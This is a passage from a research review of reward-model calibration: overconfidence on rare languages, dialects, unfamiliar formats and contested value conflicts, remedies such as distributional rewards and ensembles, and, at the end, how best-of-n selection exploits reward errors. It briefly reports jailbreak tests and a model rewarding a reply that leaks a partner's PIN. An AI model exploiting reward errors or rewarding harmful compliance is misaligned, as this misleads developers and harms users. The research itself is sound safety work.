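When both answers score low, the energy is high, which is treated as a sign that the comparison is unfamiliar. This measure is appealing because it can be computed from the two scores alone, without access to the training data or the model's internals.

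LeVine and colleagues report the energy score's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar comparison has a higher energy than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The AUROC was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% when both were translated, which is weak for a filter. If the paper's second measure has its usual definition, a threshold that lets through 95% of familiar comparisons would also let through 71% of those with translated answers. The model's own confidence was an even worse signal on the scrambled text.

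The energy score may perform poorly because it depends on the level of the reward scores, while Bradley–Terry training depends only on the margin between them. Scores of 2 and 0 give an energy of −2.13, and scores of 102 and 100 give −102.13, yet both pairs have the same margin and so the same training loss. A low score can also simply mean a bad answer, so two poor replies to an everyday question may look unfamiliar. The energy score is also meant to detect unfamiliar text, and the model is not always overconfident on unfamiliar text. In this experiment, a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would have flagged all the translated prompts, on which the model was better calibrated than usual.

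### More languages, but a different kind of model

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest study to a larger version of the translation experiment. It covers decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability to each option in a fixed list. Companies use them to route requests or block harmful ones. Decision models aren't reward models, but they have the same weakness, because other software acts on their probabilities without a person checking.

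The study covers 25 leading open-weight models, 17 kinds of task and 14 languages. The models answered matching versions of the same questions in different languages, so differences in difficulty between unrelated test sets couldn't distort the comparison. In English, average confidence on these questions was only 0.4 points above accuracy. The table shows results for some of the other languages. The last column gives each language's accuracy among answers above a confidence threshold that yields 95% accuracy in English.

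| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Added overconfidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 2.3 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 2.7 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 3.5 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 2.7 | 90.0% |
| Mean of 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 1.6 | 92.6% |

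(Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) Confidence fell only about half as far as accuracy. Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. In Tamil, someone relying on the English threshold would accept twice as many errors as intended, 10% instead of 5%.

This is the expected pattern, and on a decent scale, though it isn't perfectly regular. Malay has far less text online than German, yet the models lost no more accuracy in Malay and their confidence tracked the drop more closely, perhaps because Malay is so similar to Indonesian. Overconfidence also varied by question type. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on average, so overconfidence did not grow. On safety questions in Swahili, it grew by 11.6 points. These questions involve judging whether something is harmful or toxic, which is close to what developers ask of reward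 models.

The base model also made a large difference. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Overconfidence in Tamil grew by 5.3 points for the Qwen3.8 group and 1.5 points for models built on Gemma 4. When a developer fine-tunes on English examples, the model's ability in Tamil evidently depends on what the base model had already learned.

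Du and colleagues also found a problem with testing rare languages by translating English questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points on items that people had translated, but by only 0.6 on items that a language model had translated for the study, and overconfidence didn't grow on the second group. Because the two groups contained different items, the researchers also had the models answer identical questions in both translations. The models did better on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. A test set translated by a language model could therefore make a model look well calibrated in Tamil when it isn't calibrated for what Tamil speakers write.

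Training on common cases can make a model overconfident on rare ones. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested language models on two benchmarks, one with 29 languages and one with 42. After fine-tuning on instructions in widely used languages, the models could also become much more confident in rare languages, with little or no improvement in accuracy there. The study didn't test reward models, but the same could happen to one trained mostly on English comparisons if that training teaches it to give larger margins in every language.

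### Newer reward models on ordinary prompts

Recent calibration results for reward models themselves mostly come from standard benchmarks. Thies and colleagues evaluated every reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that was trained with the Bradley–Terry method. They pooled the probabilities for all four answers to every prompt before computing the expected calibration error (ECE).

The paper describes a comparison between models' ranking by overall ECE and their accuracy rankings in each category. The rankings matched less closely for mathematics than for safety, so a well-calibrated model isn't necessarily good at mathematics. The comparison doesn't measure calibration error on mathematics prompts, so it doesn't show that reward models are worse calibrated on them. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small slip can ruin a mathematical answer, whereas the quality of a safety answer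 can vary by degrees, and confidence can vary with it.

The appendix also defines the probabilities oddly, dividing each answer's score by the sum of all four scores. For scores of 5, 3, 3 and 3, this gives the first answer 36%, while the generalisation of Bradley–Terry to several answers, which uses e^r in place of r, gives it 71%. Adding 100 to every score would change the 36% to 25% but leave the 71% unchanged. "Score" in that formula probably already means e^r, since the researchers write elsewhere that models often output its logarithm. If they used raw scores, the ECE values would be a poor measure of the confidence the models were trained to express.

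Two other 2026 papers report good calibration for new types of reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes models that assign probabilities to quality ratings. On the original RewardBench, a Qwen 2.5 baseline with 32 billion parameters had an ECE of 26.7%, the new model 10.6%, and a version with further fine-tuning 5.2%. The calculation sorts answers into bad, normal and good, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the ECE of a pairwise margin. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in 186,000 real chatbot conversations. They describe these models as well calibrated on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, but only after they used half of the same benchmark to fit a formula that converts margins into confidence. The result shows that the margins contain useful information about accuracy,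 but not that the raw margins can be taken at face value or that the same conversion would work on unfamiliar prompts.

Evaluations of process reward models come closer to testing hard and unfamiliar cases. A process reward model estimates the chance that a partly finished solution, usually to a mathematical problem, will end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared these estimates with actual success rates and found that they were consistently too high. The error was larger on difficult problems from recent AIME contests, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and when a weaker language model was writing the solution. Some of the error has little to do with rarity, because the process reward model gives a partly finished solution the same estimate whichever language model will finish it, even though a stronger one is more likely to succeed.

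### Studies that measured only accuracy

Most work on rare languages, dialects and subjects reports how often reward models choose the right answer but not how confident they are. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, the model may have become badly overconfident, or its confidence may have fallen to 65% too. Accuracy alone is enough to establish overconfidence only when it is below 50% on some group, because a model's confidence in the answer it scores higher is never below 50%. The model is then overconfident on that group by at least the difference between 50% and its accuracy.

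Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) created *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, and human reviewers helped them remove badly translated prompts. They tested 25 models of three types. Compared with English, accuracy fell by more than 8% on average for ordinary reward models, which output a score, and for policies trained directly on preferences, whose own probabilities can serve as scores. It fell by about 3% for language models asked to act as judges. URM, a reward model built on Llama 3.1, was right 79.8% of the time in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more available text. Better translations also raised accuracy, so some of the loss came from translation errors.

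These results are consistent with a reward model that has learned less about rarer languages. The benchmark reports only which answer scored higher, so it doesn't show whether URM's margins were smaller in Hebrew than in Spanish. Researchers could compute calibration from the same test by saving the scores.

Dialect makes text unfamiliar in a subtler way, because the words are mostly the same. *Rejected Dialects* rewrote the prompts and answers in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into African American Language, using rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in standard English, but when it was worded "What my partner iPhone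 PIN?", the model gave the higher score to a reply that gave out a number.

The same study compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. On the rewritten RewardBench answers, every model favoured the standard version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The results were mixed on 2,365 texts that people had actually written or spoken in African American Language, paired with human translations into standard English, and 11 of the 17 models leaned towards the African American Language version. The human texts had no prompts, which may have affected the scores. But speakers had rated the naturalness of the automatic rewriting at only about 3 out of 5, so part of the large effect on RewardBench could be due to stilted text. Researchers repeatedly have this problem when they manufacture rare cases, because the changes that make the text unfamiliar in the intended way also make it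 unfamiliar in some other way.

Reward benchmarks cover social and moral judgement only sparsely. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, converted existing data sets on safety, morality, ethics and stereotypes into pairs of answers. They tested 27 models and examined five in detail. Those five chose the safe response in 84.0% to 92.2% of pairs and the action that follows a social norm in 88.0% to 95.1%. On ETHICS, a collection of problems based on different moral theories, their average accuracy was 70.3% to 75.1%. They were highly accurate on duties, justice and character traits, but near chance at judging which of two situations is more pleasant, which is the test of utilitarian reasoning.

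The low figures depended heavily on the prompt. For everyday moral judgements, the original prompt was a question about whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and the reply was a description of an action. This is a strange exchange because the reply doesn't answer the question. On short, properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the models tested, scored the acceptable action higher only 39.4% of the time. When the prompt was changed to a request for a description of a morally acceptable action, accuracy rose to 99.6%. For the pleasant situations, a similar change raised accuracy from 41.7% to 69.3%.

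INF-ORM-70B was 39.4% accurate relative to the data set's labels. Its confidence in the response it prefers can't fall below 50%, so it was overconfident by at least 10.6 points. Both versions had the same moral content, so the format caused the problem. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that their original templates are far from the chat data on which developers train reward models. The result is therefore a good example of overconfidence on an unfamiliar format, which is different from overconfidence on rare ethical problems. Anyone who measured calibration with a single template could easily confuse the two.

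*WildReward* contains another result below 50%, this time involving rare labels. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues looked for such complaints and corrected their labels, which made up about 572 examples, or 0.3% of the data. Their 4-billion-parameter model preferred a proper refusal in 28.5% of the relevant test pairs without the corrections and in 90.4% with them. The uncorrected model must therefore have been overconfident by more than 20 points on dangerous requests. On harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer 97.0% of the time, and the corrections lowered that figure to 72.0%.

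Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded margins but chose not to compare them between models, because each model has its own scale. In their data on gendered pronouns, the average absolute difference in score between the female and male versions of a sentence, by occupation, was 0.002 for one reward model and 27 for another, Eurus-RM-7B. The Bradley–Terry formula would turn a margin of 27 into near certainty. Yet they found that Eurus's pronoun margins were about as large as the numerical noise from scoring the same text in batches of a different size. Eurus's developers also used a modified training objective, so its scores probably shouldn't go straight into the formula. For such models, researchers have to find the right scale on familiar prompts before measuring confidence on rare ones.

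### Whether rarer means worse calibrated

There is no direct evidence that reward models are worse calibrated on rare prompts, as would be expected. The only experiment that varied the prompt alone found slightly better calibration, though prompts seemed to have little effect on that model's scores. Results from the same small model support the expected pattern for unfamiliar answers, but only up to a point, because its confidence recovered on obviously broken answers. Decision models follow the pattern more consistently across languages, so it is reasonable to expect something similar from current reward models in Swahili or Tamil.

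The reward model's ECE was already 14.5% on ordinary English summaries, and translating the answers added 5.5 points, so most of the miscalibration was present before the text became unfamiliar. Bai and colleagues found almost no miscalibration on familiar text, so calibration can differ more between two reward models than between common and rare material within one of them. Measuring how much rarity adds to miscalibration would require naturally occurring rare prompts, fresh human labels for them, and several current reward models whose calibration on common prompts is known.

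## Confidence when values conflict and people disagree

Fresh labels can show whether a reward model is right only if people agree on the answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and a reward model scores A higher with 95% confidence. The model correctly predicts the majority's preference but underestimates how many people prefer B, because its confidence implies that only 5% would choose it.

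### Matching the majority or matching the split

Whether this model is overconfident depends on which labels researchers compare it with. If they combine the votes on each pair into one label, the label for such pairs is always the majority's choice, A, but if they use one randomly chosen person's vote, the label is A only 60% of the time.

| Confidence in A | Compared with the majority's choice | Compared with one person's choice |
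|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right 100% of the time, underconfident by 5 points | Right 60% of the time, overconfident by 35 points |
| 60% | Right 100% of the time, underconfident by 40 points | Right 60% of the time, calibrated |

The Bradley–Terry probability is meant to be the chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer, so the right-hand column fits it better. The difference also affects the policy, because 95% confidence corresponds to a margin of 2.94 and 60% to 0.41. With β = 1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of answer A by 19 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second.

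*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators. 100 people had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hypothetical classifier that predicts the exact vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 against the majority's choice, so it looks worse than a real classifier, RoBERTa, which had 0.14. Dividing RoBERTa's scores by a temperature lowered its ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. (With two options, this distance is the gap between the predicted and actual share.) Simple corrections can do better. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that calibrating an overconfident model trained on majority labels recovered most of the annotators' split on ratings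 of how severe cyberbullying is.

Even ECE computed from individual votes can miss errors. Suppose votes split 90 to 10 on half of all pairs and 50 to 50 on the other half, and a model always gives 70% to the more popular answer, or to either answer when they tie. The answers it favors receive 70% of the votes overall, so its ECE is zero, yet it is 20 points off on every pair. Baan and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote split for each item separately, which takes many votes per item.

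A model can learn to predict how votes split without seeing many votes on each pair. The Bradley–Terry loss and the Brier score are both lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true share of votes, so single votes on many similar pairs are enough in principle. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses this property to train AI judges on 50,000 prompts with one label each, as an alternative to 5,000 prompts with ten each. Its labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Single votes would help much less with a rare value conflict, because there are few similar pairs to learn from.

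### What people disagree about

Disagreement is common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two data sets previously public only with combined labels. Most of the prompts were real user requests.

Four annotators compared each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference in these ratings as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They called a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent.

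The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. This kind of filtering makes contested pairs rarer in training than in use, so a reward model may have little chance to learn to recognize them.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of divergent pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
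|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

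The small percentages are rough. Three of the researchers labelled 50 pairs from each data set to check the categories, and they agreed only moderately. Still, it is clear enough that people mostly disagreed about style or about what the user was asking for, and that errors contributed to a minority of cases.

The best-studied disagreements are therefore everyday ones. A conflict between one person's privacy and another's safety might not appear in a sample of 50 pairs, and no comparable set of human votes seems to exist for such cases.

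### Reward models' confidence on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident when annotators disagree. For each data set, they trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority's choices and another on every individual vote, both built on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the models' average confidence on about 500 held-out pairs from each data set.

| How the annotators voted | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
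|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most saw a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divergent | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Divergent, with significant preferences both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The models were nearly as confident on response pairs where annotators disagreed as on those where they agreed, and the MultiPref model trained on majority labels was most confident where annotators disagreed most strongly.

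That model must have been overconfident relative to the votes. A divergent pair in MultiPref has at least one of its four votes on each side, so a model's choice can match at most three of them. The model's average confidence of 79.8% is nearly 5 points above this 75% maximum. The true gap is probably larger, since some pairs split evenly and the model sometimes picks the less popular answer. But part of the gap comes from how the pairs were selected. If 90% of people prefer one answer, four annotators will still disagree about a third of the time, and the pair will look more contested than it is.

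Training on all votes lowered confidence on MultiPref by 12 to 14 points on both agreed and divergent pairs, and by 8 points on pairs that most annotators rated a tie. This reduces overconfidence on pairs where annotators disagree, but it probably makes the model underconfident where they agree.

### When two values conflict

Human votes on rare value conflicts are scarce, so researchers have started to generate the conflicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did this, though it tested policies and not reward models. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict, along with versions in which the user clearly favors one of them. In one example, a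 user wants to tell a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, and asks for no caveats. After filtering, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

Twelve leading models responded to the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored every response on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and found that the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

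They also compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the company's published specification for how its models should behave, using three language models as judges. The judges found all five answers in violation or unclear in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the five models disagreed strongly. The researchers traced some of these failures to principles that contradict each other. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time, largely because they interpreted the specification differently.

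This matters for reward models because developers also use AI judges with written principles to label preference data. If judges interpret the same document differently, labels for such cases will be inconsistent, and collecting only one label per pair will hide the disagreement. That is an inference, because the study has no reward model scores and no human vote on who was right. The requests are also artificial, so nobody knows how often users make similar ones. But the method could supply rare conflicts for testing reward models' confidence.

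Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the best-known conflict in reward models themselves. They trained 54 small models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons or both. Here is how often the models scored the right answer higher in four tests of refusal:

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
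|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse requests in the "Do Not Answer" set | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Answer safe requests that sound unsafe | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

On the first two tests, the models trained on both kinds of data were wrong more often than right. Since confidence in a comparison can't fall below 50%, they were overconfident on average by at least 8 points on the first test and 19 on the second.

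In other cases, the evidence is against conflict causing overconfidence. The models trained on both kinds of data gave scores closer to zero, with smaller margins, even when they chose correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as weaker calibration, but a less accurate model should have smaller margins, and judging its calibration would require comparing its confidence with its accuracy. Bai and colleagues had found that Anthropic's reward models were slightly underconfident when trained on both kinds of data. Mixing the two values seems to make a reward model less confident, though still overconfident on some refusals.

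Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the combined models got right only 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one specialised model got right. This comparison exaggerates the loss. When one specialist nearly always favours refusing and the other nearly always favours answering, one of them will almost always be right, so the pair sets an unfairly high standard for a single combined model.

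Their analysis of the networks is more informative. They identified the tenth of neurons most active for each value. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one value lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the combined model. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two specialists tended to shift the model's accuracy in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tests there was little pattern. So the two values seem to compete for the same neurons, at least in these small models.

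Some conflicts become easier to resolve if the reward model knows whose values to apply. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 sets of values from World Values Survey respondents, each combined with 16 sets of style preferences. GPT-4o wrote the answers, which differed in the values they expressed, in style or in both. Two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges chose between answers in 165,888 comparisons.

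With a user's full profile, including about 200 statements of values, the best model was right about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, but this isn't an independent result, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The gap does show that models have trouble finding the relevant value in a long description of a person. When the user's values favoured one answer and their taste in style favoured the other, and no instruction said which mattered more, the models followed style 33 percentage points more often than values. Without a profile, they leaned towards secular answers, another sign that a reward model has value leanings of its own, some of them inherited from its base model. Ghate and colleagues measured choices, not confidence, so it remains unknown whether margins shrink when a profile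 leaves the choice unclear.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain in general terms how an ordinary reward model handles disagreement. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income or the instruction to judge harmlessness. They prove that, with unlimited data covering all pairs equally, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

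This rule depends on how many people prefer each answer and ignores how much they care. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units, but only 20% of users prefer the answer that mentions grants. A reward model that matched this split exactly would score that answer 1.39 lower than the one that leaves them out. Calibrating the model to the split corrects its confidence, but the answer it scores higher can still be the worse one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

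Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer, representing how different people would score it. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person prefers a to b is

p = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a leads by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both are 2, it is only 64%. A second version predicts probabilities for a fixed list of possible scores.

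They trained these models on Anthropic's data without labeling which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. In the first version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variance in scores with helpfulness data alone, 77% with harmlessness data alone and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model had detected the hidden conflict between the two goals.

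The researchers then tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts. The second version initially did so for 32.1%, but the rate fell to 13.4% when the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

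Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the spread represents disagreement, not uncertainty from lack of data. But when a conflict is rare, the model has to learn the spread from few labels, so the spread may be as unreliable as the average.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues adapted the method to make fuller use of annotators' votes. Their mean-and-variance model converts the difference between two answers' scores into predicted shares of votes. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted shares close to the actual ones. It also accounts for the fact that a person who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. A separate model for HelpSteer2 predicts how many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the answer as divisive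 if both 1 and 5 are likely.

The researchers tested how well each model separates strongly divergent pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the chance that a divergent pair looks more contested than an agreed one, and guessing would score 0.5. For the ordinary models, they treated a small margin as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
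|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best new model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the better Bradley–Terry model's on both data sets, with little or no loss of accuracy. But with an AUROC of about 0.65, it still ranks the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time.

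On MultiPref, some of the gain may also be available without a new model, by reversing the signal of a model whose AUROC is below 0.5. Nemotron, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400, so treating its *large* margins as signs of disagreement would have given 0.600, close to the new model's 0.615. Reversing the signal would have helped very little on HelpSteer2, where the ordinary models scored close to 0.5.

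Even a weak detector can help people find cases to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the ratings model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts from WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant answer every time.

### Several reward functions instead of one

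A developer can also represent a split in people's preferences with several reward functions that disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, three of five equally weighted functions would score A higher and two would score B higher. Only the order of each function's scores counts, so the gap between them can be any size.

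With p̂ as the ensemble's share for a pair and p* as the people's share, an ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of size O(1/ε), meaning at most a constant times 1/ε, is always enough.

To see why, suppose we could copy the complete preferences of k randomly chosen people into k reward functions. For each pair, the expected squared error would be p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k people must do at least as well as the average, so 25 functions can reach ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. The required number doesn't depend on how many people or prompts there are, but under this argument a typical error of 1 percentage point would take 2,500 functions.

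Nobody can observe people's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Instead, they train up to eight reward models in sequence, the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error. On four data sets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that gives all its votes to one answer.

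That standard is easy to beat. On a 60–40 pair, such a model has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, but an ordinary reward model with a margin of 0.41 gives a Bradley–Terry probability of 60% and has no error. The comparison doesn't show that an ensemble predicts splits better than one well-calibrated reward model. The ensemble's main advantage is that a developer can then train a separate policy on each of its reward functions and offer users answers from different points of view.

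### Adaptive margins

For subjective judgements, another approach is to vary how large a margin each label demands. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed this for chatbots that play fictional characters, where even experts find it hard to say which reply is better. Their loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − M), with M = L_rejected − L_chosen.

L measures how unlikely an answer is under the reward model when it is used as a text generator. If the chosen answer is much more likely than the rejected one, M is positive and training requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a larger margin. If the chosen answer is less likely, M is negative and a doubtful label has less influence.

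On characters absent from the training data, adding M and a term that preserves the model's ability to write raised accuracy from 50.8% to 63.4% for consistency with the character's background, and from 52.0% to 59.2% for how attractive the portrayal was. The full system also trains on pairs it labels itself, which brought the average gain over Bradley–Terry to 13 points.

A later version, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is subtitled "Dynamically Calibrating Reward Models for Subjective Ambiguity", but M depends on the probabilities the model assigns and contains no information about how people split. The 2025 experiments tested accuracy, not calibration. The loss also changes what a margin means, because training fits the labels to σ(margin − M). If M is 2 and the model has correctly learned a 60–40 split, the raw margin is 2.41. The Bradley–Terry formula converts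 that margin to 92% instead of 60%.

### Splits that should not count

One objection to all these methods is that a model shouldn't match every split among annotators. If 30% of annotators overlook a mistake in a calculation, the answer is still wrong. Baan and colleagues call separating real disagreement from noise, such as careless or dishonest labelling, an important challenge. Other splits include views that a developer has good reason to reject, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

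One reply is that most disagreement isn't error. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of votes, citing evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect what they consider polite. The causes of disagreement found in *Diverging Preferences* support this reply for ordinary requests, but don't show that it holds for rare ones, where errors could easily be more common because annotators know less about the subject.

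Predicting how people will split on a question doesn't commit a developer to honouring that split. If people divide 60 to 40, the developer can still have the policy refuse, ask what the user meant or present both views. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, though they add that neutral wording can hide a bias and that too many refusals make a system less useful. But these options require someone to act on the predicted split. In ordinary reinforcement learning the score trains the policy directly, and an objectionable view held by 40% of people shrinks the margin between two answers' scores just as a harmless difference in taste would.

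Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population and still keep some calibration, but the guarantee is loose. If the typical error is 1 point and the best possible reward function disagrees with people 5% of the time, removing every function that disagrees more than 31% of the time could raise the typical error to 26 points in the worst case. Because this method removes unpopular functions, it would also keep a popular mistake and could discard a sound minority view. For example, users who complain about proper refusals, as in the data that Peng and colleagues corrected, could be in the majority.

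A developer can't tell from vote shares alone whether the 40% made a mistake, have different tastes or object on principle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found out by reading the answers. Reading millions of everyday comparisons would be impractical, but a developer could read a few hundred rare value conflicts and ask annotators for their reasons along with their votes.

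## How overconfident rewards are exploited and whom they harm

An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder a developer selects for high scores, the more often they choose overrated answers. This can happen without anyone intending it, though people can also exploit a reward model's errors on purpose.

### Why the winning score is too high

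Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives each one its true score plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. There is a 94% chance that at least one error is more than one standard deviation above zero. Because the answers are equally good, best-of-n keeps the one with the highest error. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*), so the winning score is too high by an average of 0.9 points if the errors' standard deviation is 0.5, and 3.5 points if it is 2.

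Since the answers are equally good, the reward model should be 50% confident that people would prefer the winner to a typical answer. A reward lead of 0.9 corresponds to 71% confidence, and a lead of 3.5 to 97%.

So far the errors do no damage, because any of the 16 answers would have served the user equally well. Now let the true quality of the answers vary too, with a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with independent normal errors, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is on average

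Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

For the best of 16 answers, this gives:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's average lead in score | Winner's average lead in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

A random choice would score 0 in both columns. The apparent improvement is twice as large with the noisier reward model as with the less noisy one, but the actual improvement is half as large.

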